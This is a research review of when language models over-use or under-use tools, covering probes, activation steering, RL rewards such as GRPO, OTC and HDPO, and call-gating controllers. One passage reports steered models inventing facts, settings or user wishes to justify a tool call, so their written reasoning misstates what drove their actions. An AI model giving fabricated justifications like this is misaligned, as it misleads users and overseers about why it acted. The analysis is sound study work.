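About 92% of Qwen3-8B's wrong actions on arithmetic were calculator calls on problems it could solve alone. A person who can work out 34 × 75 but picks up a calculator isn't failing to act on what they know. The call is a mistake only if it uses extra resources or makes the answer worse, and the need label records neither.

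Habit is another possible cause. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, propose that models have a built-in lean towards calling. They trained sparse autoencoders on six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. This gave them one set of features that were more active before tool calls and another that were more active before requests for missing information. Let m be the average activity of the call features minus that of the no-call features. They then fitted the formula

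P(call) = σ(βm + β₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and a model would be undecided at m = 0. In all six models β₀ was positive, so a model was undecided only when the no-call features were more active.

A positive β₀ is weak evidence of bias by itself, since m = 0 isn't necessarily a neutral point. If the no-call features tend to take larger values, even an unbiased model would be equally likely to call or not at some m below zero. The follow-up experiment is stronger evidence, because when Shi and colleagues shifted the hidden states to cancel the offset, five of the six models improved by 4 to 17 percentage points on questions where they shouldn't call, with little loss on the others. However, they built the no-call features from requests for missing details, so the offset may be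 weak evidence of bias on questions that a model could answer from memory.

A model that leans towards calling a tool should call too often, but still more often when it needs help than when it doesn't. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B fits this pattern but Llama-3.2-3B doesn't. Qwen3-8B also called too often on one test and too rarely on the other, so a lean could explain both results only if it changed with the tool or the task.

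### Changing the call from the inside

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds by changing the hidden state and watching what the model does, a method called activation steering. Cheng and colleagues steered along the action probe's direction on questions where the model had made a needless call or missed a necessary one. Steering one way stopped at least 94% of the needless calls in both models on both tests. Steering the other way produced at least 98% of the missing calls, except for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, where it produced 66%.

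They did not steer along the need direction because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what a model believes internally. But it would still be useful to count how often the model calls a tool under steering. A change in that rate would mean the need signal has some influence, while no change over a wide range of steering strengths would make the case for a gap much stronger.

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a model with the opposite habit to Shi and colleagues' model. Its middle layers indicated almost perfectly when it needed a tool, yet it seldom began a call. They used a probe to decide when to steer the model and in which direction. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the F1 score, which is high only if a model makes most of the right calls and few wrong ones, from 0.18 to 0.50, and lowered the false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.05. A general push towards calling would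 have raised the false positive rate, so the probe's information must have helped.

Steering can also change which tool a model calls. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), it switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of held-out pairs of tools across eight models. But a readable signal doesn't guarantee control. Outside tool use, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that near-perfect internal representations had little practical benefit. The best of four methods for correcting the model's output had no net gain at its standard strength and corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at a high strength.

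### Decisions that come before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that, before a model writes its first word of reasoning, a probe can predict whether it will call a tool. The paper tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call and on a set of questions from BFCL. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and dataset, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

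A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. If the prompt offers no suitable tool, anyone can guess that a sensible model won't call one, even if the model reaches that conclusion only by reasoning. The early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

To test whether the hidden states cause the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the hidden states that came before reasoning, separately for examples with and without a call. They used the difference between the two averages, v, as the steering direction. They then replaced each hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative value discourages calls. The table shows how often the strongest setting reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 held-out examples.

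| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. However, most of GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call stayed the same.

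Steering changed the reasoning as well as the action. When it induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the average length of the reasoning grew from 420 tokens to 735. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model concluded that it should set the volume to 100 and made that call. Two language models judged the reasoning for the 62 induced calls and agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. A model's written explanation can therefore be a poor guide to what caused the call.

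Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reply, so their experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning determines by itself whether the model calls a tool. With reasoning off, the same setting induced calls in only 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call examples, compared with 62% with reasoning on. Reasoning may simply have made the reply longer, which gave the steering more chances to work.

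### Where a changed decision lands

A model that stops making a wrong tool call may still choose the wrong action. It might answer directly, ask for a missing detail or decline, and only one of these may be correct. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* tracks which action the model takes instead when steering changes its decision.

On When2Call, a classifier chose which of Phi-3.5-mini's decisions to steer. It selected 200 wrong decisions, and steering changed the action in 153 of them, but only 107 became correct and 46 became a different error. It also selected 93 correct decisions, and steering made 52 of them wrong. The net gain of 55 correct decisions doesn't show how often steering replaced one error with another or introduced a new one.

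The same change in a model's behavior can be right or wrong depending on the request. Suppose steering makes a model ask for more information instead of calling a flight-search tool. Asking is right if the user left out the departure city. If the tool can't answer the question, both calling it and asking for more information are wrong. If the user had already supplied every detail, calling the tool was correct and steering introduces an error.

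The results were better for Qwen3-8B. Of 87 cases in which the model called a tool but should have declined, steering corrected 38 and turned 14 into other errors. The best of 59 random directions of the same size corrected only 8. But adjusting the scores of the possible actions directly, without changing any hidden state, corrected 37. Qwen3-8B was the only one of three models to meet criteria set before the final test. However, steering was applied to only six of its decisions that were already correct. It made none of them wrong, but six cases are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 39% on such decisions.

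Random directions are an important control because steering along them sometimes works as well as steering along the direction chosen to correct errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions matched or beat the chosen one. For Mistral-7B, the chosen direction gained 12 correct decisions, while random ones gained 29 on average. Cheng and colleagues report no such control for their own steering of Llama-3.1-8B, so part of its near-perfect success could come from the size of the push rather than its direction.

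*When Does Correction Become Repair?* also reports that the classifier was about equally accurate across the middle layers, while the effect of steering dropped sharply over the same layers. A layer where researchers can read a signal easily may therefore be a poor place to change the decision.

### What models say they need

Wu and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their tool calls. They asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, using three wordings that did not mention tools. In a separate run, they gave each model the tool and recorded whether it made a call.

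A stated need for help predicted tool calls in only some models. On the entity task, GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when its output indicated that it needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched even when its output indicated that it didn't, and its outputs sometimes overstated its need and sometimes understated it. Llama-3.2-3B searched for almost every entity, so its stated need could not have predicted its calls.

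A model's actions can match its stated need for a tool much more closely when it states that need immediately before acting. When Cheng and colleagues tested this, Qwen3-8B acted against its own yes-or-no answer on only 2% of arithmetic problems, although those answers were a poor guide to actual need. Qwen3-4B did so on 4% of arithmetic problems but 36% of TruthfulQA questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the agreement to models staying consistent with text they have already written. The agreement also suggests that these models can often act on a judgement once it is in the text. The information that the probe extracts from the hidden state doesn't seem to reach the text.

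### Can a call reveal what a model believes?

Wu and colleagues treat each call as a sign that the model expects the tool to be useful, and call this its "perceived utility". Economists make a similar inference when they work out people's preferences from what they buy. But a call alone can't reveal an expectation, because other things affect it too. Suppose a model calls whenever

ĝ + b > ĉ,

where ĝ is the gain it expects, b is a habitual lean towards calling and ĉ is the cost it assigns to a call. A model with no habit that expects a gain of 0.02 and treats calls as free will call. So will one that expects a gain of 0.30 and assigns a cost of 0.10, and so will one that expects no gain at all but has a strong enough habit. The formula is itself generous to the model, since it may not compute anything like an expected gain.

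Tool calls also depend too much on the set-up to directly show what a model believes. Llama-3.2-3B's call rates differed widely between studies, and Toolformer's rose sharply under a looser rule for starting a call, though its stored knowledge was the same. For the same reason, a direct answer doesn't show that a model is confident in its knowledge.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing one factor at a time. For example, they could vary the tool's stated failure rate while keeping the question, the tool's price and the rest of the prompt fixed. If calls fell steadily as the stated failure rate rose, and fell most on questions where a failed call would do the most harm, researchers could reasonably conclude that the model takes expected benefit into account. If the number of calls stayed the same, they could infer little from it about what the model expects from the tool.

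## How does training produce these errors, and can it correct them?

Developers often train models to use tools through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. This reward doesn't discourage needless calls, and models often make more calls as training goes on. Several research groups have changed the reward or the training examples to favour fewer calls. In their tests, the number of calls often fell by more than half, usually with little change in average accuracy. These studies don't directly measure missed calls, so it is less clear whether the trained models still call a tool when they need one.

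### Why easy questions don't discourage calls

An outcome-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, no matter how many calls the model made. This explains why training doesn't remove needless calls, but not why it can add them.

The increase can come from the way training turns rewards into changes in the weights. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times, and the software computes an advantage for each attempt:

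A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. It gets three of four attempts right when it runs code and one of four when it answers directly. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantage averages +0.5 for attempts with code and −0.5 for direct attempts, so training makes the model more likely to run code.

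If the model gets an easy problem right all eight times, every attempt's advantage is zero, so training does nothing to discourage an attempt with five needless calls. The same weights handle easy and hard problems, so a habit of running code learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Zeng and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that keeps only questions with both right and wrong attempts, so problems the model always solves have no influence on its training.

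A bonus for using tools would make overuse worse. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 to the reward for any right answer that involved a tool. If the model gets the easy problem right all eight times and runs code in four of them, the reward is 1.1 for the attempts with code and 1.0 for the rest. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the small bonus pushes the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong did on the hard problem.

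### Calls before and after training

Zeng and colleagues tracked tool calls while training three sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. Each model learned first from worked examples and then from a reward based only on the outcome. During reinforcement learning, the 7B model's average on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls. The 3B model's calls also rose rapidly.

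The paper also reports a 65% increase in calls during training, but this figure matches the gap on simple GSM8K problems between the models trained with reinforcement learning and the general open models. The whole gap is due to ReTool-32B, since the other three trained models average 0.87 calls, about the same as the general ones.

Some of the added calls were probably useful. The 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% before this training to 40% after it, while its calls rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per problem. Outcome-only training doesn't always increase calls on easy questions. On the much easier GSM8K problems, the 32B model's calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per problem after training.

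To judge how many calls were excessive, Zeng and colleagues ran each model 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning. For each problem, they recorded the most calls used in any correct answer, then averaged these maximums across problems. After training, the models made more calls than this average. The extra calls weren't necessarily wasted, because a trained model may solve problems it couldn't solve before, and those may require more calls.

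*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a case in which more tool calls looked like an improvement. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines numbers to reach a target, reinforcement learning raised the average number of calls per attempt from less than one to about one, and accuracy also rose.

How often models learn to search also varies. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) reproduced Search-R1, which trains models to search using an outcome-only reward. On Natural Questions, the 7B model averaged 3.28 searches and the 3B model 1.74. They suggest that larger models rely more on tools unless training penalizes calls. But those models were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. With GRPO, the averages were 1.70 and 1.43, so the training algorithm mattered more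 than model size.

Training with tools may also change what a model can do without them. Zeng and colleagues found that, without tools, ReTool-7B solved 1 of 60 AIME problems in at least half of its attempts, compared with 9 for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suggest that its own reasoning may have declined. Another possibility is that the model had learned to build its answers around code and did badly when a prompt ruled out code. At 32B the difference was small, as the trained model solved 10 problems and the general one solved 11.

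### Better examples

One remedy is supervised training on examples that use a tool only where it is necessary. Qian and colleagues did this with SMART and report 24% fewer calls and 37% better overall performance. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, their models maintained accuracy with a fifth as many calls.

Fixed examples, like labels shared by all models, may not match what a particular model knows. Wang and colleagues make this objection to supervised training in general and argue that reinforcement learning can adjust to each model and question.

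Preference training can also use the model's own attempts. Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Zeng and colleagues built such pairs from 1,024 attempts on the GSM8K training problems. The preferred response reached a right answer with few tool calls, such as none or one, and the other used many.

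ReTool-32B then made 82.8% fewer calls, or 2.56 fewer per problem, and its accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Qwen3-8B made only 22.7% fewer calls and gained about 1 point. These averages mostly reflect easy problems, because GSM8K problems made up about 96% of the test set.

On the harder AIME problems, ReTool-32B's calls fell from 3.1 to 1.2 on the 2024 exam, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 exam. Its accuracy rose on both. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 10 points on the 2024 exam and rose almost 7 on the 2025 exam. Each exam has 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B solved about three fewer problems in 2024 and two more in 2025, which could be chance.

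Zeng and colleagues describe a recipe in which the preferred response always has fewer tool calls. These preference pairs can teach a model to stop making needless calls, but not to make calls it would otherwise miss. To teach that, a trainer could add pairs for questions the model gets wrong without tools, where a right answer that uses a call is preferred over a wrong answer that doesn't.

### How a flat penalty can cause underuse

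Another remedy is to reduce the reward by a fixed amount for every tool call. This can teach a model to skip searches it needs, especially if the penalty starts before the model has learned to search well.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each search subtracts 0.10. On easy questions, the model is right 95% of the time with or without a search. On hard questions, it is right 30% of the time without a search. A search raises this to only 35% early in training, when the model writes poor queries, but would raise it to 80% after practice.

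The table compares a flat penalty with a conditional one, which applies only to questions the model answers correctly in at least three quarters of its runs without tools.

| Question | Answer directly | Search, flat penalty | Search, conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hard, early in training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hard, after practice | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

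With the flat penalty, searching on a hard question early in training receives less reward than answering directly. The model learns to stop searching, so it never gets the practice that would make searching worthwhile. The conditional penalty still discourages searches on easy questions but lets the model practise on hard ones.

GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, and four of them include a search. The rewards are −0.10 with a search and 0 without, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of −1 and +1. Training then discourages searching as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer, even though the search penalty is only a tenth of the reward for a right answer. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can produce models that avoid tools instead of learning when tools help.

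Under the value-of-information rule, a flat penalty equal to the real cost of a call leads to the right choice if the model already uses the tool as well as it can. The problem arises when training sets the penalty too high or applies it too early. A conditional penalty, however, does not penalize repeated searches on hard questions. A developer could add a penalty equal to their real cost once the model has learned to use them.

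### Rewarding economy only in right answers

Wang and colleagues' method, OTC, multiplies the reward for correctness by a score for efficiency, so a wrong answer earns zero however few tool calls it took. When they added the two scores instead, models earned more reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

In the GRPO version, let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the fewest calls in any right attempt at the question so far. The efficiency score is 1 when m and n are both zero. In other cases it is

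cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n = 0, and sin(πm / (m + n)) if n > 0,

where c is the maximum number of calls, set to four for search. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without searching, a right answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one and 0.50 with four. If every right answer so far has taken at least one search, and one was enough, then a right answer earns 1 with one search and 0.87 with two.

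The next table shows results on Natural Questions. Accuracy is in percent.

| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, OTC | Searches, outcome-only | Searches, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 | 35.5 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 | 44.4 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 | 44.6 | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 | 44.4 | 1.70 | 0.99 |

The 7B model with PPO had the largest reduction in calls, 68.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, only the 3B model with PPO lost accuracy. The PPO version doesn't track n, so it lowers the reward for every call, including necessary ones. The 3B model's loss of accuracy fits the problem with flat penalties, although the 7B model avoided such a loss. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell models to search only when necessary, so the new reward may not explain the whole reduction.

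After OTC training, the models averaged about one search per question on Natural Questions. The training clearly removed repeated searches, but these averages don't show that the models learned when to answer without searching. If every attempt includes a search, the GRPO version can't detect that a direct answer would have worked, so it sets n to 1 and gives a single search the full reward.

A trainer could fix this by running some attempts with the tool switched off and others with a forced call. The reward could then favour direct answers when the model succeeds alone and calls when it succeeds only with the tool. If both kinds of attempt fail, neither choice deserves a reward. Paired runs require more computation, and with only a few attempts of each kind, the trainer would still misclassify some questions by chance.

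Luck affects OTC too, because a single correct guess can set n to zero. A model with a 10% chance of guessing the answer has a 99.5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts. After that, a correct answer that used one search earns 0.87 instead of 1. The harm is limited because wrong answers earn nothing. If the model is right 90% of the time when it searches, searching still earns an average of 0.78, compared with 0.10 for guessing. *CARE-PO* (2026) also objects that OTC's reference number depends on the model's own attempts and therefore drifts as the model changes.

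OTC also reduced calls to a code interpreter. The 7B maths model averaged 0.7 calls per problem on the 2024 AIME instead of 2.1, with accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. On the 2025 exam, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

Such small tests make it hard to compare methods. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts its reward to the problem's difficulty, reports that OTC caused a 14.2% drop in accuracy. That figure matches the 1.5B model's fall from 23.3% to 20.0%, again one problem out of 30. AdaTIR reports 44.4% fewer calls on the 2024 AIME and a gain of 6.6 points, or two problems. AdaTIR also allowed one call per problem, whereas OTC allowed three.

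*ToolSciVer* (2026) tested an efficiency reward based on OTC on a different task, checking scientific claims against figures and other evidence. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the efficiency term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two tests. It also halved the average response length. The model had learned to call tools somewhat less often, even though the test prompt encouraged their use.

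### A small charge for each call

Zeng and colleagues used a simpler reward that subtracted 0.05 for each tool call when the answer was right. They applied it to models that had already completed outcome-only training, so that they could learn to use the interpreter before the penalty began.

| Model and test | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, with charge | Calls, outcome-only | Calls, with charge |
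|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3 | 92.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 35.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 24.2 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Averaged over the three tests, tool calls reportedly fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, though the table's counts for the 32B model give 58%. Average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. The 7B model's calls fell by 86% on GSM8K and 49% on the 2024 AIME, so the penalty seems to have reduced calls most on the problems where the model had the least need for them.

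The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Zeng and colleagues increased the number of attempts per question from 16 to 32 when they introduced the penalty, so the new reward may not account for the whole effect. They also tested different sampling settings with what they describe as the same reward. The 7B models in those tests averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls, close to the outcome-only model's 5.1, and the paper doesn't explain why the average in the main result is 1.7.

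### Separate training signals for accuracy and efficiency

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that when a single reward combines accuracy and efficiency, a strong penalty on tool calls suppresses useful ones, but a mild penalty has almost no effect. The mild penalty is too weak because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers.

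The argument about mild penalties holds when a group contains both right and wrong attempts. If all the attempts are right, a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. Rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, in equal numbers, give advantages of +1 and −1, just as rewards of 1.00 and 0.50 do. Models most often get every attempt right on easy questions, so a mild penalty can still discourage needless calls on them.

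Yan and colleagues' HDPO method calculates two advantages for each attempt. One compares accuracy across all attempts. The other compares efficiency among only the correct attempts, using a score of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. Training weights the efficiency advantage at 0.15 and the accuracy advantage at 1.

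This design delays the pressure to make fewer calls. Early in training, few attempts are right, so the model mainly learns to solve problems. The pressure grows as it gets more answers right. But the accuracy and efficiency signals change the same weights, so improving efficiency can still lower accuracy.

Yan and colleagues trained Metis, an 8B model that uses code, web search and image search, to answer questions about images. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on examples of tool use. They left out questions that the base model had answered correctly in all eight attempts without tools, so that Metis wouldn't learn to call tools on easy questions.

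Training with HDPO raised scores on five tests by 1.1 to 3.1 points compared with training for accuracy alone. Raising the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered all five scores by 0.8 to 3.7 points. Yan and colleagues think the higher weight made the model avoid tools it needed. That would be underuse, but the comparison doesn't include call rates that could confirm it.

*Act Wisely* reports in its abstract that Metis cut tool invocations "from 98% to 2%", and its introduction names standard GRPO as the comparison. The introduction describes these invocations as *redundant*, but the paper gives no method for counting redundant calls separately, and neither the paper nor its project page has a table of call rates. The figure is therefore better evidence of a large fall in overall tool use than of a fall in needless calls.

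The 2% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation for some of Metis's gains. Metis scored 65.2% on WeMath, compared with 38.8% for its base model, and Yan and colleagues credit its use of Python for complex calculations. If Metis called tools on only 2% of WeMath problems, those calls could account for at most 2 of the 26.4 points. Either it called tools much more often on WeMath or most of the gain came from better reasoning without them.

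### The price built into a reward

Each of these rewards determines how much a call must improve accuracy to be worthwhile, even when the developer hasn't set that threshold explicitly. The next table gives the threshold for one search under each reward, assuming that the model is right 90% of the time with the search and sometimes right without it.

| Reward | Smallest worthwhile gain, in percentage points |
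|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' charge of 0.05 | About 2 |
| HDPO with a weight of 0.15 | About 9 |
| OTC with GRPO and a limit of four searches | About 12 |

Under OTC, for example, a search has an average reward of about 0.78 (0.90 × 0.87), so it is worthwhile only if the model has less than a 78% chance of answering correctly without it. The HDPO figure assumes that half the attempts include a search, and it would change if that share did.

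None of these thresholds is based on what a search actually costs or what a right answer is worth. If a search costs half a cent and a right answer is worth a dollar, the search is justified if it raises the chance of a right answer by half a percentage point. A model that had learned OTC's threshold exactly would skip many worthwhile searches in that setting. OTC's threshold would be about right if a right answer were worth only four cents.

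A developer whose prices change would therefore need a way to adjust how readily the model calls tools. According to *CARE-PO*, earlier methods let users choose among levels of tool use when the model runs, but didn't train the model for each level.

These rewards also count only the number of calls, so a free calculator and a paid search count the same. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that agents made fewer calls when they reasoned longer before acting, and that more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, so an agent can make fewer calls without lowering its total cost. OTC and ToolSciVer avoided this trade-off in their tests because their responses also became shorter.

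### Restraint on new questions and with new tools

The best evidence that models trained to search less also do so on new kinds of questions comes from Wang and colleagues. They tested models trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with five other sets of factual questions. The 7B model trained with PPO made 1.1 to 1.9 searches per question, compared with 3.3 to 4.3 after outcome-only training, and its accuracy rose on all five sets. The 3B model was slightly less accurate on four of them.

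The 7B model trained with GRPO learned to answer many questions without searching. It averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it answered at least 57% of the questions directly. It averaged 0.74 on PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built with many obscure subjects. On both sets, its accuracy was about 2 points higher than after outcome-only training. It is reasonable to search more for obscure subjects, but these averages don't show whether the model searched on the right questions.

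The same model may have become too reluctant to search on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions take several steps. Its average number of searches fell from 2.5 to 0.94, and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. Stopping after one search works for a single fact but fails when the first result only identifies what to look up next.

There is much less evidence about new tools. Wang and colleagues trained separate models for search and code. Zeng and colleagues used only a Python interpreter and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to search engines. Metis had the same three kinds of tool in training and testing. A model that has learned not to run Python on easy arithmetic may still use a search engine unnecessarily, and one that has learned to avoid searching may also avoid a more reliable tool.

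### Whether underuse would appear in the results

A model may underuse tools after training even if its average accuracy hasn't changed. Removing distracting calls may improve some answers while removing necessary calls makes others worse, and the two effects can cancel out.

Wang and colleagues come closest to checking this by comparing answers question by question. On Natural Questions, their 7B model trained with PPO got 6.9% of questions wrong that the outcome-only model got right, and got 6.5% right that the outcome-only model got wrong. On HotpotQA, the figures were 8.7% and 8.6%. Skipped searches may explain some of the lost answers, but others may be due to chance or a worse query. Forcing the model to search again on those questions would help separate these causes.

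Tool productivity, their main measure of efficiency, is the number of right answers divided by the number of calls, so it can hide underuse. For the 3B model trained with PPO, it rose by 51% on Natural Questions even though accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A model that answered 30 of 100 questions correctly and made only one call would have a tool productivity of 30, far above the trained model's 0.35, no matter how many of its 70 wrong answers a search could have corrected.

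Zeng and colleagues group questions by the model's success without tools, so one could look for missed calls among the hardest questions. But they report average calls and accuracy after training, not how often the model still skips a call that would help. Yan and colleagues give examples of Metis still using a tool when it needs one, such as searching for the dimensions of the Tomb of Cyrus, but these examples don't show how many useful calls it misses.

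## What can be done without retraining the model?

Developers can change how often a model calls tools, and on which questions, by rewording the prompt, having separate software approve or block each call, or steering the model with a classifier that predicts whether it needs a tool. In tests, some of these controls removed a third or more of the calls with little change in average accuracy, though one of those averages combines a model that gained five points with another that lost ten. Anyone can edit a prompt, but a classifier on hidden states requires open weights.

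### Asking the model to call less

Sun and colleagues tested five instructions on When2Tool, ranging from one that made tool use mandatory to one that forbade it. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" saved only 0.06 of about 1.3 calls per task and lowered accuracy by one point. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly saved 0.46 calls, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points because the models also skipped calls they needed. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each call saved per task lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

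The six models responded differently to the request to use tools sparingly. Accuracy fell by 16 to 19 points for the three smaller Qwen models. For Qwen3-32B and the two Llama models, accuracy changed by −0.8 to +2.0 points, and calls fell by 20% to 23%. The effect also depends on the task. On 450 chained tasks that take three calls each, the same request cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's calls from 1,719 to 83, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.6%.

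Telling a model its budget doesn't work well either. Wu and colleagues gave models $10,000 for a set of questions and told them the price of each call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still went over budget. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even when a call cost more than $50. Software can enforce a limit by refusing further calls, but then the budget goes to whichever questions come first.

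Asking a model to judge the value of each tool call can backfire. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that answers questions about images, its tool calls rose from 2.73 to 5.88 per question and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%.

Some models benefit from reasoning in writing about whether they need a tool. On When2Tool, this led Qwen3-14B to make 28% fewer calls, with a loss of 1.7 points of accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% in the same way. Both Llama models scored lower than they had with no tools at all. A developer who tracked only the number of calls would have mistaken these results for an improvement.

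### Approving or blocking each call

ToolGate, a controller by Liu and colleagues, lets the model propose a tool call and then decides whether to run it. Using it requires control of the software between the model and the tool, but no access to the model's internals.

The controller takes the question, the model's reasoning so far, any earlier calls and results, and the proposed call. A small language model turns this text into 384 numbers. ToolGate adds nine more for details such as which tool the model proposed and whether it has already used that tool. A logistic regression converts all of these numbers into a score. If the score is at least 0.5, the call runs. Otherwise, the software skips the call and notifies the model with a fixed message, and the model continues without the result.

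Qwen3-VL-30B made many tool calls that ToolGate could remove. Without ToolGate, 11.8% of its calls turned a wrong provisional answer into a right one, 9.9% did the reverse, and the other 78.3% changed nothing immediately. The table shows averages over five image benchmarks.

| Model and training data for the gate | Accuracy (%) | Calls per question | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, no gate | 70.8 | 2.73 | 100% |
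| 30B, other datasets | 71.2 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 30B, same benchmarks | 72.5 | 1.02 | 67% |
| 235B, no gate | 75.2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| 235B, other datasets | 75.3 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 235B, same benchmarks | 73.9 | Not reported | 63% |

The results from gates trained on other datasets are the most useful evidence, because those gates kept accuracy steady on questions that were not in their training data. The 1.65-point gain for the 30B model is less informative because, judging by the reported counts, the gate's training data covered all or nearly all the questions in four of the five test benchmarks.

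ToolGate's savings also depend on how little these tools helped. With the cut-off raised to 0.7, the 235B model made 0.05 calls per question and was still 74.4% accurate. Switching the tools off might have worked almost as well, but Liu and colleagues' main comparison omits that option. A simpler gate based only on which tool the model had proposed achieved 1.31 of the 1.65 points, although it allowed more calls. Much of what ToolGate learned is therefore that certain tools seldom help this model.

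### Using the model's confidence

With a confidence gate, the model drafts an answer and keeps it if its confidence in the draft passes a threshold. Otherwise, it calls a tool and answers again. FLARE did this for retrieval in 2023, and *TAPS* (2025) does it for other tools. *TAPS* measures confidence by the probability of the model's top prediction alone, because the gap between the two most likely predictions was only weakly related to answer quality.

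*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve on six question sets. Of these, 27 were established measures of uncertainty, and they were often more useful than the newer, more complex methods.

Another measure is agreement between several answers to the same question. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) compares how much computation the measures need. A measure based on token probabilities takes one run of the model, while agreement among N answers takes N runs. Grouping answers that mean the same thing takes further runs of another model.

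Whether those runs are worthwhile depends on their length. At the GPT-4o-mini prices quoted earlier, ten answers of 100 tokens each cost about 0.06 cents to generate, and a search costs half a cent. The check is worthwhile if it avoids a search on more than 12% of questions without reducing accuracy. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, ten of them cost 1.2 cents, so searching every time would be cheaper.

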